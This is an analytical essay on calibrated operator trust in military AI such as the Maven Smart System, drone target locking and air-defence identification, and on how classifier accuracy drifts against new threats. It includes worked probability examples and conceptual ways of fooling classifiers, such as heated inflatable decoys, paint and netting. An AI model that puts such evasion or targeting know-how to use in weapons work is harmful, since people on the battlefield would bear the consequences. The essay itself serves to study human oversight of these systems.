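# Calibrated trust in military AI that loses accuracy against new threats

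## Military AI, its operators and the argument in outline

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in images, tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, steer drones and sort intelligence. Most of these systems leave a decision to a person, so the result depends on how well the software performs and how much the person relies on it. Trust is calibrated when a person trusts a system about as much as its performance warrants, and trusts it less when performance drops. This is hard to achieve in war because developers test a system against known threats, and the enemy can then adopt new ones.

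In an invented example, an artillery unit receives software that searches drone pictures for rocket launchers. In acceptance testing, 95 of every 100 objects it labels "launcher" are launchers, and the crew finds about the same in its first two months in the field. Then the enemy sets out new inflatable decoys with heaters inside to imitate warm engines, and only 60 of every 100 labels are right. The software still draws the same box with the same word beside it, so the crew keeps accepting the labels, and about four in ten of its strikes hit decoys.

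### What operators see and decide

An operator is anyone who uses a military AI system's output to act or decide. Operators include drone pilots, intelligence analysts and the commanders who approve strikes. What they see and their chance of catching a mistake both vary a good deal between systems.

The launcher software is an image classifier. Developers show such a program many pictures in which people have already marked the objects, and adjust it until its labels agree with the human labels. It can then label new pictures. The operator sees the picture and the label together and decides whether to accept the label. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 US Army exercise in which a program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers with the image in front of them confirmed the choice, and the system sent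 a message to a wheeled rocket launcher.

Drone pilots have less time. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision against enemy targets, and a human operator makes the final decision about what to attack. With the most common function, the pilot clicks on an object in the video while the radio link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the link, as the Kyiv Independent explained in *AI drones in Ukraine*. At a test that NPR described in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. If the link fails after the drone locks on, the pilot cannot reverse the decision.

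Some drones also propose the target. Their recognition software has an average range of about one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The same study found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Such short training lets many more people do the work, but gives them little time to learn where the software goes wrong.

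Air defenders usually see tracks on their screens rather than images. Tracks are symbols for objects in the air, each with an identity such as friendly, hostile or unknown. In the US Army's Patriot missile system, software does much of the work, while the crew monitors it and can step in. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, included Patriot among the weapons in which it saw automation spreading. A newer command system merges data from many sensors into one air picture. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* presents this as a gain in awareness and speed. It probably is, but a wrong identity on such a display looks the same as a correct one.

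Similar tools are reaching the cockpit. In a test that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, AI gave the pilot of an F-35 fighter an independent identification in flight for the first time, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026). The model identified ambiguous emitters (signal sources such as radars), and the company says this helped the pilot decide faster.

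### The Maven Smart System

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. The best-known military example is the US Maven Smart System, which Probasco (2024) classifies this way in *Building the Tech Coalition*. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, that the software company Palantir built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, and that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. From 2022 the corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

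A targeting officer of the corps describes the working steps in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. A satellite passes over, and algorithms mark objects such as missile launchers and radars in its images. The marks appear in Maven for the whole staff at once, and analysts accept or reject them. The staff then checks each detection against lists and standards that the commander has already approved, which cover which targets matter most, when a target qualifies for attack and how to attack it. Detections that pass these checks go to a digital workbench, where the staff ranks the targets and sends them to the units that will fire. Probasco writes that Maven also carries the request for approval up the chain of command and can store damage assessments afterwards. Several operators may therefore handle one mark, and those who work on the later steps may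 see a target nomination without studying the image behind it.

The attraction is speed. Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had more than two thousand. Army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, or one every 3.6 seconds. In a passage of Manson's book that Kraus quotes, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." The remark conveys the pace of the work but leaves open whether those detections should have been accepted.

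Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). During that period the United States went to war with Iran, and another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Maven is now also used for logistics and disaster relief, according to War Room (2026), an Army War College publication. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A single system is easier to work with than several, but it may leave operators with fewer separate sources for checking what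 they see.

In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that Maven was used in Iran to combine radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identify the unit best placed to strike a target and propose how to carry out the attack. Klare adds that it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab.

Chatbots entered military work partly through Maven. Klare writes that developers added Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the system in late 2024. Commanders could then request lists of a given kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and get new lists based on damage reports within minutes. By May 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited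 OpenAI and other companies to replace it. Analysts who use a chatbot see finished sentences or a ranked list and decide whether to pass it on. To check an answer properly, they have to go back to the reports behind it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, similarly define it as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks. Some theorists object to using the word for software, because trust between people includes a belief in the other's goodwill and software has no will. Balis and O’Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, answer that positive expectations of how the system will behave are enough, without any belief about its motives. They do note that most definitions of trust involve vulnerability,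 which means that something must be at risk.

Reliance is behaviour, and it means that the operator acts on the system's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An analyst may doubt a label and accept it anyway because the next one is due in four seconds. A commander may believe a label but still wait for a second source because the rules require one. Konaev and colleagues note that some researchers measure trust by observing whether people take a system's advice. This is convenient, but it would record the analyst's acceptance as trust when it was mostly due to time pressure.

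Trustworthiness is how well the system performs the task at hand, regardless of what anyone believes about it. It depends on the task and setting, so the same classifier may be trustworthy over open desert but not over forest. In the invented case, trustworthiness fell on the day the decoys were deployed, while the crew's trust and reliance did not change. Calibrated trust would have fallen too, though how to measure the match between trust and trustworthiness is a separate question.

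Over-reliance means following the system when it would be better to check or reject its output. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when following it would give better results. Both depend on the operator's other options as well as the system's accuracy. If a second drone can inspect the supposed launcher in two minutes, a crew that fires on a 60 per cent label is over-relying. If the launcher is about to fire and nobody else is near it, the same shot may be the best choice.

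Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

### From training to retirement

A system's accuracy can change over time, and the invented crew knew only how accurate theirs was at the start. Developers first train the system on example data. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform, for instance, gives companies five million annotated battlefield frames to train their models, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The buyer then runs an acceptance test, comparing the finished system's output on fresh examples with the ground truth, which is what each target really was, established independently of the system. The resulting score measures accuracy on those examples. Then the army fields the system, and operators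 begin to form their own opinion of it.

Developers update military AI after it enters use. Probasco describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a 90-day cycle of building, testing, feedback and release. Analysts helped to improve the models by accepting or rejecting their outputs. The maker of Aegis, a system that defends warships, downloads mission data, analyses them ashore and updates the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a trained program responds to sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* presents this as a way to separate true threats from other tracks.

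A military AI system can be retired for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Google let its Maven contract end in 2019 after its employees protested. Kraus recounts that another company maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped the work.

Performance drift is a change in a fielded system's accuracy that happens because the world, the enemy or the system itself has changed since the test. New decoys or a faulty update can cause it. Continuous validation means repeatedly measuring, throughout a system's service life, whether it still performs well enough for its present use. It differs from updating, since a team can retrain a model every month without finding out how often the fielded version is wrong. It also needs ground truth, because if the crew accepts a decoy as a launcher, a record of the crew's acceptances will show the label as correct.

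### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about drift, and for continuous validation as the answer, rests on five premises.

1. The accuracy of military AI falls against threats that differ from those in its training and tests.
2. The fall often stays hidden from operators.
3. Operators who do not know of the fall go on relying on the system as before.
4. Continuous validation can detect the fall in time.
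5. Operators who learn of the fall will adjust.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that there is a danger. Together they imply that operators will over-rely on the system, provided that the operators have a better option than following it. Premises 4 and 5 support the proposed remedy, and they could be false even if the danger is real.

Each premise is open to doubt. Premise 2 fails if the crew notices the fall in accuracy without help, for example from pictures of burst rubber after a strike. Premise 3 fails if operators never relied on the system much, or if they give up on it after a single bad error. The hardest part of premise 4 to defend is "in time". At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, a check that takes a week to report a fault would report it after nearly 2,400 strikes.

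Premise 5 requires the news to change what operators expect, and the new expectation to change what they do. The size of the change also matters, because a crew that switches off a classifier that is still right 60 times in 100 may do worse than one that keeps it and sends a second drone to look. A commander could also withdraw the classifier, or its developer could retrain it, and neither measure requires the crew's trust to change.

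## What it means for trust to be calibrated

The usual account of calibrated trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated machines. Lee and See, too, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. In their account, a person's beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a crew that trusts its software and intends to use it may not have time to switch it on.

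Lee and See were concerned with both too much trust in automation and too little. After a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent too much trust, and points below it represent too little.

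Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time over desert and 55 per cent over forest. An operator who uses it equally often over each expects it to be right 77 per cent of the time over desert and 73 per cent over forest. The operator's average expectation, 75 per cent, matches the classifier's average accuracy, but the resolution is poor because a 40-point difference in accuracy changes the operator's trust by only four points.

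Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each function of a system according to how well it works, and may rely on the software to find vehicles but not to tell whose they are. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's performance as well as its long-run average. The invented launcher crew's trust lacked temporal specificity because it stayed the same when the decoys arrived. If the decoys stayed for only a week, the crew could be right about the software's average accuracy over the year and still waste its ammunition during that week.

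### The trust gap

A simple way to put a number on miscalibration is to subtract:

trust gap = operator's trust − system's trustworthiness

The operator trusts the system too much when the gap is positive and too little when it is negative. The launcher crew's gap grew from zero to 35 points (95 − 60) when the decoys arrived.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) use this subtraction in a prototype that monitors trust while people work with a chatbot on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The prototype treats trust as calibrated when the gap stays within a set threshold, which its designers would lower for higher-risk tasks. They also point out that nobody observes either quantity directly. Both are therefore estimates, and either can be wrong.

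To estimate trust, researchers can ask people or watch them. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. A rating of five out of seven can't be directly compared with an accuracy of 92 per cent. Operators could instead say how many of the next 100 labels they expect to be right, which would put their trust on the same scale as accuracy, although some may never have thought about it in those terms. Researchers who watch behaviour can mistake reliance for trust, as with the hurried analyst. This risk applies to CRiDiT, where acceptances and rejections carry about 85 per cent of the weight in the trust estimate.

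Trustworthiness is also an estimate, because testers only see a sample. If 95 of 100 test labels are right, the true rate could plausibly be between about 89 and 98 per cent, even if the enemy changes nothing. Testers also have to choose what to measure. Precision is the share of a system's "launcher" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real launchers that it labels. A classifier with 95 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall deserves a lot of trust when it labels something a launcher, but much less when it finds no launchers in a valley.

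*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared how much 418 British adults trusted a skin-cancer classifier with the classifier's accuracy, precision, recall and a score that combines the last two. Participants found it hard to tell apart their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. If people cannot separate their trust from the system's trustworthiness, their answers will not give a clean estimate of either.

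Ding and colleagues found a related fault in their own prototype. Its estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task at hand. They concluded that a calibration check should use the underlying evidence rather than two summary numbers. For a military unit, this would mean asking which targets, sensors and dates the 95 per cent is based on.

### Calibrated trust and calibrated confidence

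Engineers also use "calibrated" for a property of the software alone, whereas calibrated trust depends on what a person believes. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each output, such as "launcher, 90%". These scores are calibrated if outputs marked 90 per cent are right nine times in ten, outputs marked 60 per cent are right six times in ten, and so on. An engineer can check this with labelled pictures, without involving an operator.

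A model can have calibrated confidence while its operators have badly calibrated trust. Suppose half of a classifier's labels carry a score of 90 per cent and half a score of 60 per cent, and both scores are accurate. If the screen doesn't show the scores, or the crew ignores them, the crew may treat every label as nearly certain. The reverse can happen too. A classifier might give every label a score of 99 per cent but be right only 80 per cent of the time. A crew that has worked with it for months, and has seen what the targets turned out to be, may expect eight in ten labels to be right.

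Calibrated scores are still useful because they help operators decide which labels to doubt, but they are not always informative. If half of all vehicles are hostile, a model that marks every vehicle "hostile, 50%" is perfectly calibrated but has no practical value. Scores can also stop being calibrated when conditions change, and a model may give a high score to an unfamiliar picture. Ventura and colleagues included a case in which an image had a cancer score of 98 out of 100 but scored only 11 for how well it matched the model's training data.

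### When following the system pays

Whether an operator should follow a system depends on how well the operator does without it. Suppose an operator alone identifies vehicles correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a system does so 92 per cent of the time. If the operator cannot tell which of the system's answers are wrong, the best policy is to follow all of them.

Suppose the enemy then changes its camouflage, and the system's accuracy falls to 65 per cent while the operator's stays at 80. An operator who still accepts every answer from the system will be right 65 times in 100, 15 fewer than if they worked alone. Reliance that was sensible before the change is now over-reliance.

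Schemmer and colleagues argue that, as a general rule, when a system's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow it if it performs better than they do on average, and never if it performs worse. If an operator can spot some of the errors, they should decide case by case whether to follow the system, and the two together may then do better than either would alone.

The break-even point in this example is 80 per cent. If the system's accuracy fell only from 92 to 81 per cent, the operator's trust should drop by 11 points, but the operator should keep following the system. The operator should switch to the alternative only when the system becomes worse than it, even though calibrated trust changes with every change in trustworthiness.

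Following a 65 per cent system 65 per cent of the time would also be a mistake. If the operator picks those cases at random, the expected result is about 70 right answers in 100, ten fewer than the operator would get alone. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculate how widely results can vary when a person follows a system exactly as often as it is right. If both rates are 66.7 per cent, joint accuracy on a two-way choice can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on whether the person overrides the system's wrong answers or its right ones.

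### When one error costs more than another

The example so far treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are in targeting. Suppose a commander judges that striking a harmless vehicle is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one go. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is hostile, and give a missed target a cost of 1. Holding fire then has an expected cost of p, and striking has an expected cost of 9(1 − p). Striking is the better choice when

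9(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.9.

More generally, if a wrongful strike is k times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is k/(k + 1).

Suppose that striking a target wrongly labelled "hostile" does 9 units of harm and failing to strike a hostile one does 1. If 92 of every 100 "hostile" labels are right, striking on all of them does 8 × 9 = 72 units of harm and holding fire does 92, so the label is just good enough to act on. At 88 per cent, the figures are 108 and 88, and the crew should hold fire or look again. A drift of only four points therefore reverses the decision, though it would make no difference if the two errors were equally harmful.

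The threshold can also be low. For a ship's crew facing a possible incoming missile, failing to fire at a real one may be nine times as bad as wasting an interceptor, so a probability above 10 per cent would be enough to justify firing.

The probability in this calculation is the chance that a given "hostile" label is right, which can be far below the system's overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, and a system correctly classifies 92 per cent of the hostile vehicles and 92 per cent of the harmless ones. It will correctly label 92 vehicles as hostile and wrongly label 72 harmless ones as hostile, so only 56 per cent of its "hostile" labels are right. An operator who has read "92 per cent accurate" in a manual and strikes on that basis is over-relying on the system, even though that figure is correct.

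Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person's payoffs with those of an ideally rational decision-maker. Part of any shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest from following it in the wrong cases. Because they measure both parts in payoffs, a mistake adds little to the shortfall when the AI and the person are about equally good, and much more when one is far better.

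### Measuring reliance from behaviour

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that require the operator to make a judgement, see the system's advice, and then decide. Both are proportions. Relative AI reliance is how often the operator switches to the right answer after being wrong at first and getting correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often the operator keeps the right answer after being right at first and getting wrong advice. Both measures leave out cases in which the operator and the system agree from the start, because it is impossible to tell which one the operator relied on.

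Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on people judging whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI gave no explanations, people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice about 30 per cent of the time. People who were initially right switched to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, so people could barely tell correct advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues nonetheless take the 72 per cent who kept their correct judgements as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

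The measures also have a limitation when a system's accuracy falls. Suppose that, both before and after the fall, the operator in the earlier example corrects half of their errors when the advice is right and keeps two-thirds of their correct judgements when it is wrong. The table shows possible results for 100 two-way choices, such as hostile or not hostile.

| | System right 92 times | System right 65 times |
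|---|---|---|
| Operator and system both right at first | 74 | 52 |
| Operator wrong, system right | 18 | 13 |
| Operator right, system wrong | 6 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 7 |
| Final decisions that are right | 87 | about 77 |

The operator handles each kind of disagreement as before, but the final score falls from 87 to about 77, below the 80 that the operator would score alone. Neither measure changes, because each is a rate within one kind of disagreement and does not depend on how common that kind is. To detect the harm, the operator's unit would also have to count how often the system is wrong.

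*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices. Ten followed the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Ten others used a simpler score, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. But the simpler score also records over-reliance when the advice changed nothing, for example when the system mistakes a decoy for a launcher and the operator would have made the same mistake without it.

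The finer measures may be hard to apply to ordinary military records, because an analyst who sees Maven's mark and the image together does not first judge the image alone. To get these figures, a unit would have to run exercises in which analysts judge each image before the mark appears.

### Hard cases

An operator's trust can be right on average but wrong for one type of target. Suppose a system labels 900 objects as trucks and 100 as launchers, and 96 per cent of the truck labels but only 56 per cent of the launcher labels are right. In total, 920 of the 1,000 labels are right, so an operator who expects 92 per cent accuracy has a trust gap of zero. For launchers, however, the gap is 36 percentage points. Because trustworthiness depends on the task, this operator's trust is not calibrated for strikes on launchers.

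A sensible way to divide the tasks is by differences that operators can see and that would change their decision, such as the type of target, the terrain or the weather. Finer divisions are possible, down to groups of a single picture, on which the system is simply right or wrong.

Reliance can also turn out well by luck. Suppose that a crew fires on a 60 per cent label without waiting for the second drone, and happens to hit a real launcher. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading such a decision. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the AI was expected to do better than the person. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy. In their example, a person who is right 60 per cent of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the AI is wrong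 on that occasion, it would be odd to call the person's choice inappropriate. By the same reasoning, the crew over-relied on the label even though they hit a real launcher.

Fok and Weld also ask what information the expectation should rest on, which matters a great deal when drift is hidden. On the day the decoys arrived, the launcher crew had good reason to expect 95 per cent of the labels to be right, so its strategy was sound given what it knew. But the software was less accurate than that, so the crew was over-relying on it without being careless.

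Trust in a language model's planning advice is harder to calibrate because the advice has no single accuracy rate. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that reliability is a reasonable basis for trusting software that identifies enemy vehicles, since people can in principle check what each vehicle was. Plans and forecasts of enemy intentions are harder to judge by their results, since a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rests on a spurious correlation.

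Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the broader criticism that calibrating trust presupposes known correct answers, a stable standard of comparison and a decision whose goals and options are already settled. They imagine a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter, and is then injured in a storm because the path has no shelter. The hiker needed to know about shelter more than about distance. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, which would include most labels on vehicles.

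Some parts of a plan have accuracy rates. Staff can check whether a bridge exists, whether the fuel figures add up and whether the reports a chatbot cites support its answer. If a commander asks for a list of radar stations ranked by strategic importance, analysts can find out how many entries really are radar stations, but no later observation will settle whether the ranking was right. The commander's trust can be calibrated for the entries but not for the ranking, because the ranking has no accuracy rate to compare that trust with. Pfaff proposes assessing how well people and software adapt together over repeated rounds of decisions. Commanders could learn from that, but it would not give them a probability that the next plan will work.

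### Whether trust is the right target

Another objection is that trust does not matter, because only behaviour causes harm. An analyst who accepts a wrong label sends on the same target whether they believe the label or doubt it. Raees and Papangelis argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. The link between trust and reliance is also fairly loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their own reliance on an AI in a trust questionnaire. These ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, and so accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation.

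The objection is right about how to judge success. Making operators' expectations more accurate is not useful if they still strike the same decoys. But trust is still one of the causes of reliance, and past reliance can be a poor guide to what operators will do when circumstances change. A crew that must wait for a second sensor before firing will act safely whatever it thinks of its classifier. If the second sensor breaks and the commander lifts the rule, the crew's expectations of the classifier will start to affect its decisions to fire, and nobody could have learned those expectations from its good record.

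Trust also matters for premise 5, that a warning works by changing what operators expect. This requires the same operator to follow less advice after learning that the system has become worse. The 18 per cent figure instead compares different people, and suggests that those who report more trust tend to follow more advice. It therefore does not settle how well a warning would work.

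## How accuracy falls against new threats, and why nobody notices

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that an image classifier's accuracy in the field depends on how closely the objects there match the colours, patterns and textures in its training pictures. This supports premise 1, that accuracy can fall against new threats, but how far and how quickly it falls is harder to establish.

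### What can change after the test

Hospitals have the same problem with diagnostic software. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the research and distinguishes three kinds of change, each with a military counterpart.

In covariate shift, the inputs look different from those the classifier was trained on. For example, an enemy might paint its trucks with black and white stripes, or an army might take a classifier trained on desert pictures into the snow. A striped truck is still a truck, and a person would recognize it as one, but the classifier has never labeled one. If X is the picture and Y is what the object really is, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each identity given the picture, stays the same.

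In label shift, the mix of targets, P(Y), changes, but the appearance of each kind of target, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose an enemy brigade leaves a district and most of the remaining traffic is farm lorries. A classifier that mistakes one farm lorry in twenty for a military truck will go on doing so, but a smaller share of its "military" labels will be right. Guan and colleagues note that a model from a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20 per cent do.

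Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability that an object with a given appearance X has a given identity Y. For example, an object that looks like a launcher may now be a harmless inflatable, and one that looks like a bakery van may be a disguised military truck.

A better classifier would help with some of these changes more than others. People aren't fooled by stripes, so the picture contains enough information for a model to learn to ignore them too. But if a decoy is good enough, nothing in the picture distinguishes it from a launcher, so neither more training nor a more experienced analyst will help. The operator needs another kind of evidence, such as a thermal image or a record of how the object got there.

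### One classifier in four situations

Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of hostile objects as hostile (its recall, or sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of harmless objects unlabelled (its specificity). Of 1,000 objects, 200 are hostile. The classifier correctly labels 180 of them and wrongly labels 40 of the 800 harmless objects. The operator sees 220 "hostile" labels, of which 180, or 82 per cent, are right.

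If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and h the share of objects that are hostile, then

share of "hostile" labels that are right = sh / [sh + (1 − c)(1 − h)].

Decoys lower c, the departure of enemy forces lowers h, and camouflage lowers s. The table shows one example of each.

| Per 1,000 objects | As tested | Decoys cut specificity to 80% | Only one object in twenty is hostile | Paint cuts sensitivity to 45% |
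|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 200 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Correct "hostile" labels | 180 | 180 | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong "hostile" labels | 40 | 160 | about 48 | 40 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 82% | 53% | 49% | 69% |
| Hostile objects missed | 20 | 20 | 5 | 110 |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 82% | 95% | 85% |

If the classifier labels decoys "hostile" at the same rate as real targets, about 140 decoys among the 800 harmless objects are enough to produce the second column. The classifier itself has not changed, so it would get its old score if the army repeated the acceptance test with the old pictures.

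When hostile objects become rare, about half of the classifier's "hostile" labels are wrong, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in testing. Overall accuracy rises slightly because most objects are now harmless and the classifier is good at recognising those. A commander who looked only at overall accuracy would think the system had improved.

The painted trucks reduce the reliability of the labels less, but the classifier now misses more than half of the hostile objects. Label reliability would matter most to a crew deciding whether to fire, while the missed objects would matter more to a convoy relying on the software to warn it of an ambush.

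### Drift, old weaknesses and stale data

A low score in the field may come from a weakness that the system always had and the tests missed, rather than from drift. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports a US Air Force example, an experimental program for recognising missiles that Major General Daniel Simpson described in a talk. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its own confidence was 90 per cent.

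Simpson blamed the training data. The program was still experimental, and no enemy had tried to fool it, so this was a gap in training rather than drift. The figures come from a general's spoken summary, with no count of the images behind them. Still, the case shows that a change of viewpoint can badly reduce a classifier's accuracy, and that its confidence may not reflect much of that loss.

A system can also go wrong because someone gave it old information, as reportedly happened with the target data for the school in Minab. A model can process outdated coordinates correctly, and retraining it would not update them.

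Drift and an old weakness need different remedies. The Air Force could have found its program's weakness before fielding it, by testing it from more angles, but no acceptance test can include a decoy the enemy has not yet built. Both still count for premise 1, because in both the system meets something unlike its training and test data.

### Maven's accuracy

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for a fielded military system are from 2024 and concern Maven. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. In March 2026, Air Force Times repeated the first two figures but gave the third as under 30 per cent and linked it to bad weather and poor visibility in general. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed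 killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) linked the lowest figure to deserts where the weather can suddenly change the landscape. York and Air Force Times both credit Bloomberg, so their articles do not confirm each other.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Identifying a tank 60 per cent of the time sounds like sensitivity, but a reporter might describe precision in the same words. None of the three articles includes a figure for how well soldiers did in snow. Without it, readers cannot tell whether an analyst in those conditions would have done better to ignore Maven.

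Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told The Wire China that the project's staff struggled to judge their algorithms because they had no baseline for human performance. They also thought it was unfair to compare the algorithms with people, because the algorithms could search far more territory than any person, and people could then check the results.

Manson's account of Maven's moves between regions is more useful for premise 1. The team had trained the early algorithms largely on drone footage from the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or much of anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores began to recover after the Americans redirected satellites,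 collected images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the algorithms.

Manson said in that interview that the recovery took time, but Manson spoke of retraining the algorithms overnight in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Both could be true if each round took one night and the team needed many rounds. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine by May, about three months after the invasion began.

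This is strong evidence that accuracy depends on training conditions, since Maven's accuracy fell when the conditions changed and rose again after training on the new ones. The initial fall happened because its developers had not trained it for snow or for that kind of war, not because of Russian countermeasures.

More recent sources do not update the 2024 percentages. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the system's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. The 60 per cent figure is therefore best treated as a measure of past performance.

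Progress at sea has been mixed. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson added that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt ship tracking. Some makers of drone boats preferred their own software, which they had trained on less data.

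Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, gives reasons to expect such problems to continue. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced computer-vision models for Maven. Approval procedures freeze a model once it is approved, and secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they would need to retrain it. The problem is worst in targeting, where it may matter whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-90, and an enemy can blur such distinctions by modifying its equipment. Pierson nonetheless supports the technology and argues for fielding much more of it, faster.

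Pierson also sees some hope in foundation models, which developers train on very broad data before adapting them to a task. These models need fewer labelled examples and carry over better to new sensors and surroundings. This could make inputs that look new less of a problem, but Pierson gives no test results from a military setting. It would not help with a decoy that looks exactly like the real thing.

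### An enemy who adapts

Guan and colleagues describe a study of models that predicted deaths in hospital, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and declined gradually. An enemy may change faster than hospital patients do and, unlike them, can choose changes that defeat the software. If a classifier fails on 2 per cent of test pictures, and the enemy discovers that all the failures show trucks under netting, it can put netting on every truck.

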